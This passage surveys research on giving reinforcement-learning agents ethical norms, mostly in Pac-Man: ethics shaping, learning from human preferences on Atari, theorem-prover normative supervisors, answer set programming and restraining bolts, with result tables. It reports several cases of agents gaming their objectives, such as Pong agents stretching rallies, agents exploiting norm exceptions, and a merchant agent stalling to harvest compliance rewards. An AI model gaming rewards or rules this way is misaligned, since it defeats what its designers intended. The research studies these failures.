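The Pac-Man experiment requires demonstrations of the same task the agent has to perform. Wu and Lin had already proposed a way to avoid this in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018). They assume that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing. Recordings of people shopping or walking around could then help teach a shopping robot how to treat others, even if nobody in them is doing the robot's job.

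Their method trains a single policy on the ordinary reward plus a correction H:

- If the agent is more likely than people to take an action, and people almost never take it, H is a penalty: −c_n × D.
- If the agent is less likely than people to take an action, and people very often take it, H is a bonus: +c_p × D.
- In all other cases, H is 0.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's action probabilities differ from people's. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose there are only two actions, and the agent chooses the first with probability 0.9 while people choose it with probability 0.05. Then D = 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.95), or about 2.4. The designer sets the multipliers c_n and c_p and the thresholds for "almost never" and "very often".

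Wu and Lin tested the method on a grid task and two driving tasks, none of which is an arcade game. In the grid task, a robot must cross a 10-by-10 grid of squares to fetch milk. The grid contains 16 babies, five of them crying. When the robot enters a baby's square, it comforts a crying baby but hurts a quiet one. The ordinary reward is 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for any other step, so the babies don't affect it.

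With ethics shaping, the robot crossed fewer quiet babies, comforted more crying ones, and learned the route almost as quickly as before. Wu and Lin also report that it helped more babies than the "humans" did, which were computer-generated random walks that followed the two rules about babies with a probability of 0.95. This comparison doesn't show that the robot behaved better than a person would.

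Obeying the rule probably also did little to hurt the robot's performance in this task. The room has 48,620 shortest routes to the milk, all 18 steps long, and Wu and Lin expected some of them to avoid the quiet babies while passing many of the crying ones. A robot that took such a route would obey without taking any extra steps. In Pac-Man, a player that obeys the rule loses the points for eating ghosts, and no choice of route can make up for them.

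Glazier and colleagues expect the method to find many norms that do not exist, because an action can be rare without being wrong. They also object to the number of settings the designer must adjust by hand. Noothigattu and colleagues see another drawback in using a single policy, because an observer cannot tell whether the ordinary reward or the ethical correction led to a particular action.

### Learning from human preferences on Atari

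Researchers had used real human judgements in the ALE before the Pac-Man experiment, though not to add a moral rule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on seven Atari games without giving them the score-based reward. The agents had to learn what to aim for from people who compared short clips of their play.

A person watches two clips of one to two seconds and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign a reward to each moment of play so that preferred clips get higher totals. If the predicted totals for clips A and B are R_A and R_B, the model gives the probability that a person prefers A as:

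P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) ÷ ( exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) )

If A's total is 2 and B's is 1, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is about 73%. If people keep choosing B, training lowers A's total relative to B's. Meanwhile, the agent learns to maximise the predicted reward, and people receive new clips of its improved play.

Christiano and colleagues collected about 5,500 comparisons between short clips of each game from contractors and judged the results by the real score. They also trained agents on artificial answers that always favoured the clip with more points. These agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in Beam Rider and Pong, but never caught up in Breakout or Space Invaders. Human answers usually worked about as well as the artificial ones or slightly worse. In Q*bert, an agent trained on human answers failed to complete the first level, perhaps because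 short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, human answers worked better than training on the score with a comparable method, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. However, each result with human answers comes from a single training run.

Another result in Enduro comes closer to an ethics experiment, because the agent learned to forgo points it could have earned. The game rewards overtaking, but Christiano and colleagues used about 1,300 comparisons to teach the agent to stay level with other cars. It did so for a substantial part of the game, though changes in the background confused it. However, this training replaced the goal of the game, whereas a norm restricts how the agent may pursue the original goal. The researchers also did not count violations.

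Their work showed a risk of learned rewards that is also relevant to norms. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the predictor captured only part of what mattered. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped prevent this. In the Pac-Man study, by contrast, the demonstrations were complete before the agent began to learn.

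A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), combined comparisons with demonstrations, which helped agents in games where points are hard to find, such as Montezuma's Revenge. It explains that Atari is useful for this research because the true reward is known, so researchers can check objectively what an agent has learned. Obedience to the ban on eating ghosts can also be checked objectively, because the program can count every ghost Pac-Man eats.

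### A teaching game instead of the Atari original

Unlike the Atari games in the ALE, the Berkeley version of Pac-Man is a small program for students, and the agents described here received features such as the distance to the nearest dot, not pixels. The experiment on limiting the probability of being caught also used an existing Pac-Man program and a short list of features. These results do not show whether an agent that learns from the screen could infer the same norm, or whether it would tell a scared ghost from a normal one by a detail such as its colour.

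Researchers could investigate this with Toybox or HackAtari, but no known ethics study uses either framework. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) presents a large collection of games for testing moral behaviour, but all 25 are text adventures, in which the agent reads descriptions and types commands.

HackAtari, built by Delfosse and colleagues, can change the rewards and mazes in Ms. Pac-Man, so a researcher could penalise an agent for eating ghosts in one maze and then test it in another. Agents' scores collapsed when Blüml and colleagues changed the maze, so an agent trained not to eat ghosts might also start eating them in a new maze. The researcher would have to record how often the agent had a chance to eat a ghost as well as how many it ate, because an agent that gets lost in the new maze could eat none simply because it never reaches a power pellet.

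## Checking written rules while the agent plays

In the ghost-eating experiment, the norm became a weight in a reward function. To let Pac-Man eat one of the two ghosts, the researchers would have had to collect new demonstrations and train a new rule-following policy. The weight also cannot be used to explain any particular move.

An alternative is to write the norm down and check the agent's moves against it during play. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that had already learned to play for points and a separate program, the normative supervisor, that removes forbidden moves before the agent chooses. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) tests the supervisor on more norms and over more games. Both papers use the same version of Pac-Man and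 maze as Noothigattu and colleagues, with one blue ghost and one orange ghost that move at random.

The supervisor repeats the following steps at every move:

1. It receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether each ghost is scared, and the moves that the walls allow.
2. It translates this information into facts, which are short statements in a formal language.
3. It combines the facts with the written norms.
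4. It runs SPINdle, a theorem prover, which derives every conclusion that follows from the facts and norms.
5. It deletes the forbidden moves from the list, and the agent makes the remaining move with the highest Q-value.

If the agent's favourite move is allowed, the supervisor changes nothing.

### Defeasible deontic logic

The norms are written in defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions. "Defeasible" means that further information can overturn a conclusion, as when an exception overrides a general ban. The logic has five main parts:

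| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Describes the current state | The blue ghost is scared |
| Strict rule | Gives a conclusion that always follows | A ghost in the next cell is within range |
| Defeasible rule | Gives a conclusion that follows unless something overrides it | Pac-Man must not eat ghosts |
| Defeater | Blocks a conclusion without establishing another one | The ban lapses once Pac-Man has eaten a ghost |
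| Priority | Settles a conflict between two rules | A duty to eat orange ghosts outranks the general ban |

The letter O marks an obligation. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so "Pac-Man must not eat the ghost" becomes O(not eat ghost). An action is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if a defeater explicitly makes an exception for it.

The norm bans eating, but the agent's only actions are North, South, East, West and Stop. Counts-as rules connect the two by stating that one thing counts as another in a certain context. In this game, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within reach in that direction.

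To establish a defeasible conclusion, the prover must find a supporting rule whose conditions are met. It then checks that every rule supporting the opposite conclusion either has an unmet condition or is overridden by a stronger rule. The running time grows in proportion to the number of rules and statements, so the logic is practical to use during a game.

### A scared ghost one step to the north

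Suppose Pac-Man is at position (2, 3), with no walls around him, and a scared ghost is at (2, 4), directly to the north. The prover reaches a verdict on North as follows:

1. The facts are that Pac-Man is at (2, 3), the ghost is at (2, 4) and the ghost is scared.
2. A counts-as rule places a ghost at (2, 4) in Pac-Man's "north range".
3. The norm gives O(not eat ghost).
4. A linking rule states that if the ghost is scared and in north range, and Pac-Man must not eat it, then he must not move north.
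5. All the conditions hold and no rule supports the opposite, so the conclusion is O(not North).

The Stop action is harder to judge because a ghost may move into Pac-Man's cell while he stands still, and the game then counts the ghost as eaten. Neufeld and colleagues therefore treat any action that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost as a violation. A ghost is in range of an action if it is within one step of the cell where Pac-Man would end up.

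| Action | Pac-Man's next cell | Steps from the ghost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | (2, 4) | 0 | Forbidden |
| Stop | (2, 3) | 1 | Forbidden |
| South | (2, 2) | 2 | Allowed |
| East | (3, 3) | 2 | Allowed |
| West | (1, 3) | 2 | Allowed |

The agent receives the list South, East, West. If its Q-values are 300 for North, 140 for East and less for the others, it moves east instead of north. The enforced rule is stricter than the norm, since the ghost might have moved away and left Pac-Man free to stand still. If the ghost were not scared, the linking rule would not apply, and the supervisor would allow North even though the move could kill Pac-Man, leaving the policy to avoid death.

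The linking rule in step 4 is a workaround because, as *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) explains, this version of the supervisor recognises a violation only if the prover can derive a ban on the move itself. The method fails when either of two moves would fulfil a duty. Deriving the right moves from the duty makes both obligatory, and because Pac-Man can make only one move at a time, each obligation forbids the other move.

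A second version avoids this problem by assuming each move in turn and checking whether any duty would remain unfulfilled. It handles more kinds of norm but must run the prover for every possible move, so Neufeld used the faster version for the Pac-Man experiments.

### Choosing the lesser evil

Sometimes the supervisor would have to delete every move. This can happen in a corridor, when Pac-Man is between two scared ghosts and at least one is next to him, or in a dead end with a scared ghost at the opening. Neufeld and colleagues argue that these are the only two cases under the ban on eating ghosts, because two ghosts cannot block three or four exits. Their argument depends on each ghost blocking only one exit, which is true in corridors one cell wide. In a more open area, a ghost diagonally next to Pac-Man could be in range of two moves at once.

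When no move is allowed, the supervisor ranks the moves by how badly they break the norms. It temporarily assumes that a given move is obligatory, runs the prover again and calculates:

score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

A rule is defeated if the assumed move conflicts with it. The supervisor repeats this for every possible move and passes the highest-scoring moves to the agent, which breaks ties by choosing the one with the highest Q-value. Under the plain ban, eating either ghost is equally bad, so the agent's choice between them depends on its learned preference for points.

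Researchers can change the ranking by adding rules. In one test, Neufeld added a second rule against eating the blue ghost, so eating it broke two rules and eating the orange one broke only one. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate 34 orange ghosts and two blue ones, both in dead ends where there was no orange ghost to eat instead.

The ranking can also handle a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only after another obligation has been violated. The standard example in philosophy is that Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Neufeld and colleagues added the rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must do so while standing still. In a recorded state with one scared ghost directly to the east and another around the corner to the northwest, the supervisor had returned West, East and Stop as equally bad under the plain ban. With the extra rule, it returned only Stop,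 because the other two moves now broke two norms.

Counting violations is a crude measure of harm, however, because a researcher can double the importance of a norm by writing it twice. There is a proof that the slower version picks the move with the fewest violations, but Neufeld acknowledges that there is no general proof for the faster version, where the count depends on how the researcher has written the linking rules.

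### Vegan and vegetarian Pac-Man

The vegan norm forbids Pac-Man from eating any ghost. The vegetarian norm forbids only blue ghosts, and the researchers can switch to it by removing one rule, without retraining the agent.

Neufeld and colleagues tested both norms on a "hungry" policy, which had learned to eat scared ghosts for points. They also used a "safe" policy, which had learned without being able to tell scared ghosts from normal ones, so it avoided both. For the 2022 paper, they trained the agents for 250 games and tested each combination for 1,000.

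| Norm | Policy | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hungry | 90.9% | 1,607.60 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| None | Safe | 90.5% | 1,208.11 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Vegan | Hungry | 90.7% | 1,209.86 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Vegan | Safe | 91.4% | 1,216.67 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Vegetarian | Hungry | 89.3% | 1,343.80 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

The vegan norm cut the number of ghosts the hungry policy ate in 1,000 games from about 1,740 to 43. The policy scored about 400 fewer points per game but won almost as often. The rule-follower that Noothigattu and colleagues trained had similar results, eating slightly fewer ghosts and scoring slightly more points. The supervisor needed no demonstrations, but it had a complete written rule from the start.

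The safe policy ate only 67 ghosts in 1,000 games with no norm, so a low count does not show that an agent is following a rule. The hungry policy provides better evidence because it ate ghosts freely until the researchers switched the supervisor on. In the vegetarian results, Pac-Man stopped eating blue ghosts but kept eating orange ones, which general caution around ghosts would not explain.

In the first tests, in 2021, the hungry policy ate no ghosts in 100 vegan games, while the safe policy ate three. At its later rate, the hungry policy would have eaten about four on average. The difference between the earlier and later results may be partly luck, but the earlier hungry agent had also trained for only 100 games and may have ended up in different situations.

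That agent also revealed a gap in the vegetarian rules. It ate one blue ghost in 100 games, although the supervisor had detected no violation. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered a cell with a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, but the game made it scared before deciding who ate whom. Neufeld and colleagues then added norms to keep Pac-Man out of such cells when a ghost was near, and the agent ate no blue ghosts in another 100 games. The agent with more training ate none in 1,000 games even without the extra norms.

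### Time per move

On a laptop, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and 97 at most, to reach its conclusions in the vegan games. It rarely had more than 50 rules to process. Ranking the lesser evils took 45.6 milliseconds on average, but the supervisor rarely needed to do it.

This is fast enough for a game at normal speed, where an Atari agent with a frame skip of four has about 67 milliseconds per decision. At the ALE's top speed of 6,000 frames per second, the agent has only about 0.7 milliseconds, so a check of this length would more than double the time per decision. To save time, the supervisor creates counts-as rules only when they apply. For instance, it creates the rules for position (2, 3) only when Pac-Man is there.

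### Norms as weak constraints

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) replaced the special logic with answer set programming (ASP), a general method for solving problems described by rules. A solver looks for answer sets, collections of statements that together satisfy all the rules. A weak constraint is a rule that an answer set may break for a penalty. Each weak constraint has a level and a weight, and the solver first minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level, then moves down to the next.

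Every norm uses the same basic program. For each action, the solver tries combinations of whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. It rejects any combination in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent omits an obligatory action or performs a forbidden one. Each obligation or prohibition carries a small penalty at level 1, which keeps the solver from adding unnecessary ones. A norm is a weak constraint at a higher level that penalises answer sets without the required obligation.

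Hatschka and colleagues developed the method on deontic paradoxes, puzzles in which a formal system draws conclusions that people find unreasonable. They used three main examples:

- In Ross's paradox, someone has a duty to mail a letter. Standard deontic logic derives a duty to mail it or burn it, which the person could fulfil by burning it. The ASP program derives only the duty to mail it.
- In Plato's dilemma, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. In standard deontic logic, two conflicting duties make everything obligatory. Hatschka and colleagues put helping the child at level 3 and the dinner at level 2, so the only solution is to help the child.
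- In the fence scenario, a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea is exempt. Inland, a white fence still breaks the first rule, though it is better than a fence of another colour. By the sea, a fence of any colour is acceptable.

The fence scenario shows how a contrary-to-duty obligation differs from an exception. Treating "if there is a fence, it must be white" as an exception would make white fences acceptable everywhere.

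For their Pac-Man test, Hatschka and colleagues replaced SPINdle with the ASP program in the earlier supervisor's software. They also forbade Pac-Man to stop when a scared ghost could move into him. The agent trained for 250 games and played 1,000 test games under each norm.

| Norm and measure | SPINdle | ASP |
|---|---|---|
| Vegan: games won | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Vegan: average score | 1,209.86 | 1,217 |
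| Vegan: ghosts eaten per game | 0.043 | 0.031 |
| Vegan: average running time | 10.1 s | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian: games won | 89.3% | 90.6% |
| Vegetarian: average score | 1,343.80 | 1,366 |
| Vegetarian: blue ghosts eaten per game | 0.00 | 0.001 |
| Vegetarian: average running time | 9.8 s | 6.5 s |

The ASP version was clearly faster, as SPINdle took about 50% longer. It is less certain that ASP also produced ethically better results. In the vegan games, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts with ASP and 43 with SPINdle, a difference that could be chance. For the vegetarian norm, Hatschka and colleagues compared their 1,000 games with a preliminary 100 games under the SPINdle supervisor, in which Pac-Man had eaten one blue ghost. The table above instead uses SPINdle's 1,000-game results from 2022, and the advantage disappears in that comparison.

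Hatschka and colleagues also tested a "weak vegan" norm with three parts. Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless he has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating any ghost. The first part is at level 3 and the other two are at level 2. In 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate two blue ghosts and 43 orange ones. The more complex norm took no longer to check.

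### Transparency and the work behind it

The main advantage of written norms is that people can inspect them. Whenever the norms forbid every move, the supervisor saves a report of all the characters' positions and the possible moves. Researchers can feed that state back into the supervisor and see which rules led to which verdict. In one of Neufeld's tests, the norm is that Pac-Man must be benevolent. Further rules state that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a ghost counts as eating a person. A reader can therefore trace the ban on a move back to the benevolence norm.

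Only the filter is transparent in this way. The rules show why North was unavailable, but the agent still chose East over West based on learned Q-values. The reports also depend on the quality of the rules, and the filter produced no report for the blue ghost in the power pellet's cell.

Formalizing even a short rule also takes work. To enforce "Do not eat ghosts", the supervisor needs further rules for each direction and a reliable label for every relevant fact. The Berkeley program supplies the positions and the ghosts' condition directly, but with an Atari game, a researcher would first have to extract them from the screen or the console's memory. Hatschka and colleagues similarly report that even simple obligations can require many weak constraints in ASP.

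In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) notes that people often have to write norms by hand, and that finding the reasons that suspend or reinstate a norm can be even harder. Alcaraz therefore proposes an algorithm that extracts these reasons automatically.

Agents may also exploit exceptions to a norm. Neufeld and colleagues tried a version of the vegan norm that permits Pac-Man to eat any ghost once he has eaten one. In 1,000 games he violated the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, 42 of them with permission. The researchers suspect that the extra points drew the agent into situations where it could not avoid the first violation. The evidence is thin, since 55 violations are not many more than the 43 ghosts eaten under the plain norm. But the concern is general, and Alcaraz uses "norm avoidance" for cases in which an agent learns to game its norms.

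### One step ahead

The supervisor checks only the next move, so it cannot steer Pac-Man away from a corridor where two ghosts will trap him five moves later. The policy has not learned to avoid the corridor either, because it was trained without the norm.

Neufeld and colleagues tried to prevent violations at an earlier stage by forbidding Pac-Man to enter the cells with power pellets. The ghosts therefore never became scared, and he ate none. But he won only 13.9% of his games, even though he could have cleared the maze without entering those cells. The policy kept selecting moves into them, and when the supervisor removed those moves, the next-best move was sometimes Stop, so Pac-Man could stand still until a ghost caught him. The blocked cells also created dead ends. When the researchers closed off whole regions that contained ordinary dots, he lost every game.

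A smaller maze shows the same weakness with the plain vegan norm. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* describes a 5-by-3 grid with 11 dots, one power pellet and one ghost. With the supervisor on, Pac-Man ate no ghosts in 1,000 games, but Neufeld reports that the agent's win rate fell from 68.5% to 46.6% and its average score from 441.71 to 25.22. The grid has few safe places, so losing a single option can be fatal.

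Some programs plan further ahead than the supervisor. A shield, for example, works out before play which moves keep the agent safe, but it requires a model of how the game and the agent behave, while the supervisor requires only the current state and some basic knowledge of the rules. Another remedy is to use the supervisor's verdicts as penalties during training, so that the policy learns to avoid situations in which every move breaks a norm.

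## Teaching written rules through penalties during training

The normative supervisor checks only the next move, so it can intervene too late. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car whose planned route includes a private road. The supervisor intervenes only when the car reaches that road, so the car has to turn back and find another way. If the road leading there is one-way, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally.

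An agent that receives a penalty for each violation during training can learn to avoid situations that lead to violations. Q-learning passes penalties back to earlier moves, as it does rewards. Suppose a corridor always ends in a violation with a penalty of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The violation has a value of −1, the move before it −0.9 and the move before that −0.81. These negative values discourage the agent from entering the corridor, even though entering it breaks no norm.

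### A weighted sum or a strict order

The agent now has two objectives and learns a separate set of Q-values for each. Q_score estimates the discounted points that follow an action, and Q_norm estimates the discounted penalties. Q_norm is never above 0, because each move's penalty is either -1 or 0. Researchers call this multi-objective reinforcement learning, and they have two standard ways of using both estimates to choose an action.

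A weighted sum adds them together:

Q(s, a) = Q_score(s, a) + w × Q_norm(s, a)

The agent takes the action with the highest total. The weight w, a positive number, is the price of a violation in points.

A strict order, also called a lexicographic order, puts the norm first:

E(s) = the actions with the highest Q_norm(s, a)

chosen action = the action in E(s) with the highest Q_score(s, a)

The agent uses points to choose between two actions only when both are equally good at avoiding violations.

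Suppose Pac-Man is next to a scared ghost worth 200 points, and the norm forbids eating it. Whatever he does now, he can expect to earn 300 more points afterwards.

| Move | Q_score | Q_norm | Sum with w = 150 | Sum with w = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the ghost | 500 | −1 | 350 | 250 |
| Turn away | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

Pac-Man eats the ghost when the weight w is below 200, for example at 150, and turns away when it is above 200, for example at 250. The IBM study's abrupt change in behaviour as λ rose came from a similar break-even point. If the ghost were worth 2,000 points, the weight would have to exceed 2,000 to stop him. The strict order needs no weight, because it rules out eating the ghost before comparing points.

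### Norm-guided training on a small grid

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* tests both methods under the name norm-guided reinforcement learning. During training, the supervisor's theorem prover checks each of the agent's moves. If the norms forbid a move, the agent still makes it but receives a penalty of 1. The norm is the duty of benevolence, which in this game amounts to a ban on eating ghosts.

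Neufeld trained the agents for 9,000 games on the 5-by-3 grid with one ghost and tested them for 1,000. The weighted sum and the strict order led to the same policy, so they share a row in the table.

| Training | Supervisor in the test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | Off | 68.5% | 441.71 | 851 |
| Points and penalties | Off | 82.0% | 433.74 | 142 |
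| Points only | On | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Points and penalties | On | 86.3% | 448.23 | 1 |

Penalties during training reduced the number of ghosts the agent ate by five-sixths and barely lowered its score. Adding the supervisor to the trained agent gave the highest score and the most wins. The two together did much better than the supervisor alone because the agent had learned to play well while following the norm.

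The 142 remaining violations are harder to square with the theory, under which a strict order keeps violations as low as possible. With the supervisor on, the same policy ate only one ghost, so Pac-Man must nearly always have had a permitted move. The agents had apparently not learned accurate values for every situation, even on this tiny grid.

Neufeld also added a rule that explicitly permits Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost, the only ghost on the grid. After retraining, the agents had the same win rate, score and number of ghosts eaten as the agent trained only on points. The penalties therefore reflected the whole set of rules, including the exception.

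### When the size of the penalty does not matter

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* claims that this kind of training works whatever the size of the penalty. Its proof is that raising the penalty for each violation from 1 to 5, for example, makes every policy's expected total penalty five times as large, so the policy with the smallest total stays the same. The paper calls such a policy "ethical", meaning only that no other policy has a lower expected total penalty.

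The claim holds under three conditions:

- **The norm comes first.** Under a strict order, multiplying every Q_norm by five leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. In a weighted sum, the penalty and the weight multiply each other. With a penalty of 5, the break-even weight in the ghost example falls from 200 to 40. The paper cites a proof that a suitable weight exists if an ethical policy does, but someone still has to find it.
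- **All violations cost the same.** If eating a blue ghost costs more than eating an orange one, the ratio between the two penalties affects which ghost a trapped Pac-Man eats.
- **The agent learns the correct values.** The theorem concerns exact totals. An agent that estimates them from features or with a neural network may learn differently when the penalty changes.

### An agent that would not move

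Neufeld then moved to the larger maze with two ghosts, where a table of Q-values would be too big, so the agent estimated both kinds of Q-value from a short list of features. It trained for 300 games. With the weighted sum, it ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 test games, compared with 1,669 for an agent trained only on points. With only the supervisor, it ate 43, though the difference from 34 could be chance. With penalties in training and the supervisor in the test games, it ate 21.

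The strict order failed completely. Pac-Man stayed in his starting position, where he could not violate the norm.

As an invented example, suppose standing still loses 1 point per step and γ = 0.9, so it has a Q_score of −10 and a Q_norm of 0. Suppose going for the dots has a Q_score of 400 and a Q_norm of −0.01, because it carries a slight risk of a later violation. Under the strict order, the agent stands still. It would do so even if the risk weren't real, because an estimated Q_norm slightly below zero is enough to rule out a move. Under a weighted sum with w = 250, standing still gets −10 and going for the dots gets 397.5, so the agent goes for the dots.

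The paper's version of the strict order could remedy the problem by replacing Q_norm with min(Q_norm, C), where C is a threshold. Neufeld set C to 0, which changes nothing. With C = −0.1, actions with values of 0 and −0.01 would both count as −0.1, and the agent would choose between them by points. But the researcher would then have to set C by deciding how much risk to tolerate, which is much like choosing the weight.

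When Neufeld allowed Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, the agent kept avoiding both, because one of its features counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. After Neufeld split this feature into one for each colour, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones in 1,000 games. A penalty can teach an agent a distinction only if its features or its picture of the game contain that distinction.

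### Counting violations

Norm-guided training gives every forbidden move the same penalty, whether the move breaks one norm or several. This is a problem for contrary-to-duty obligations, which specify what to do after a violation. Neufeld's 2024 paper demonstrates the problem in a game called Travelling Merchant. Neufeld continued to work with the strict order in that paper and in a 2023 thesis.

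The merchant crosses a map, gathers wood and ore, and sells them at a market. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, and the merchant can fight them, hand over the goods or try to escape. Under the "pacifist" norms, the merchant must stay out of dangerous areas. If attacked in one anyway, the merchant must negotiate by handing over the goods. The map has one dangerous area the merchant cannot avoid and another that is optional but profitable.

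After norm-guided training, the merchant avoided the optional area but fought in the unavoidable one. Being there already broke a norm, so fighting and negotiating each cost 1, and fighting saved the goods. Neufeld added a step to the choice of action:

1. Keep the actions with the highest Q_norm.
2. Among these, keep the actions that break the fewest norms now.
3. Among these, take the action with the highest Q_score.

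Fighting breaks two norms and handing over the goods breaks one, so the merchant now hands them over.

On another map, a merchant that avoids the second dangerous area must pass through two others later. The trained merchant chose to enter the second area and so committed one violation instead of two. A supervisor that looks only one step ahead would have forbidden this because a permitted move was available. Planning reduced the number of violations here, but an agent trained this way will sometimes break a norm when it could obey.

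The count matters only when Q_norm is exactly equal for several actions, which is likely in a simple map but much less likely when the agent estimates values in a game with chance. Q_norm also adds up the moves that break norms rather than the norms broken, so an agent could prefer one move that breaks three norms to two moves that break one each.

Neufeld also sped up training by calculating in advance the number of violations for every combination of relevant facts and actions. Building this "normative filter" took 484 milliseconds. Training for 3,000 games then took 21 milliseconds, instead of about 4.5 seconds with the theorem prover running at every step. However, the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact, so 20 facts would give more than a million combinations for each action.

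A drawback of teaching rules through penalties is that the finished policy no longer contains the rules. If the agent breaks a rule, researchers can run the supervisor on that situation to see which rules applied, but this does not explain why the agent learned the move. If the rules were wrong, researchers have to correct them and retrain the agent from scratch.

### Penalising violations instead of rewarding obedience

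The supervisor's logic cannot express deadlines, such as a duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. Checking this duty requires a record of whether Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, which the current screen may not show. In 2019, De Giacomo and colleagues introduced a technique that provides this record. They called it the restraining bolt, after a device that controls droids in Star Wars. The researcher writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until". Software turns the rule into an automaton that tracks whether the duty is open, fulfilled or broken. The agent receives this status as part of the game state.

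The original restraining bolt gives the agent a reward whenever it satisfies the rule. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that this can make an agent stall. A rule such as "if you are at a tree, do not take wood" is also satisfied whenever the agent is not at a tree. The agent then collects the reward at every step, so it gains by making the game last longer.

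Their example is a small merchant map with a tree, a rock and a dangerous area. Gathering a resource earns 50 points and selling it earns 100. The bolt pays r points for every step on which the merchant has not broken the rule against taking wood, and γ is 0.9. From the dangerous area, the merchant has three main options:

- **Obey and finish.** The merchant sells only ore, and the journey takes 10 steps.
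- **Break the rule and finish.** The merchant sells ore and wood but loses r once.
- **Stay with the bandits.** The merchant makes 15 hopeless attempts to escape, collects r each time and finally loses 50 points.

Obeying beats taking the wood only if the reward r is greater than 50 + 100γ⁶, or about 103. Finishing beats staying with the bandits only if r is less than about 60, so no reward meets both conditions.

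Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the method. Their normative restraining bolt defines violations and subtracts points when one occurs, so a norm that does not currently apply has no effect on the reward. In the merchant example, the penalty for taking wood still has to exceed about 103, but it no longer has an upper limit, because staying with the bandits earns nothing.

### Deep networks and conflicting norms

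Early versions of the bolt stored Q-values in tables. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (KR 2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler combined the bolt with two deep learning methods, DQN and PPO. Their Pac-Man maze had 55 dots, two power pellets and two ghosts. The highest possible score was 1,795, or 995 without eating ghosts.

Standard deep learning software takes a single reward, so the penalties are subtracted from the points and their size matters again. When Neufeld and colleagues raised the penalty for eating ghosts, violations and scores both fell until they levelled off. An earlier version of the bolt, from 2025, calculated the smallest penalties that would enforce a strict order among the norms, but this took up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms.

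The researchers also had doubts about the strict order itself. If avoiding collisions always comes first, a self-driving car should never leave the garage, since any journey carries some risk. They instead searched for penalties by trial and error. A program tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, and the researchers rated the resulting agents. With one norm above another, the rating was:

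rating = average score ÷ highest possible score + b × C_low + b² × C_high

C_low and C_high measure obedience to the lower and higher norm. Each is 1 if there are no violations and 0 if there are as many as possible. The researchers set b to 10, so a loss of 0.01 in obedience to the higher norm cancels out a gain of 0.1 in obedience to the lower one. With b = 100, the same loss would count ten times as much as the gain. In one test, raising b improved obedience to the higher norm slightly and made obedience to the lower one much worse.

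The search takes about 2,500 hours of computation for norms that need 20 million training steps. Training one agent for that many steps took about five hours on one processor core, and the researchers trained five agents for each combination.

The experiments tested three main norms. "Vegan" forbids eating any ghost. "Vegetarian" here permits eating blue ghosts and forbids eating orange ones, the reverse of the rule in the supervisor experiments. "Hungry" requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reaches 100. The results are averages over 20 trained agents, each playing 10,000 games.

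| Norms | Method | Games won | Average score | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 84.2% | 1,490 | (3.71 ghosts eaten) |
| Vegan | DQN | 93.1% | 869 | 0.009 |
| Vegan | PPO | 89.2% | 839 | 0.005 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 89.9% | 1,214 | 0.053 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | 87.7% | 963 | 0.024 |
| Hungry | DQN | 82.4% | 1,438 | 0.121 |
| Hungry | PPO | 83.2% | 1,441 | 0.056 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 18.1% | 44 | Hungry 0.406, vegan 0.093 |
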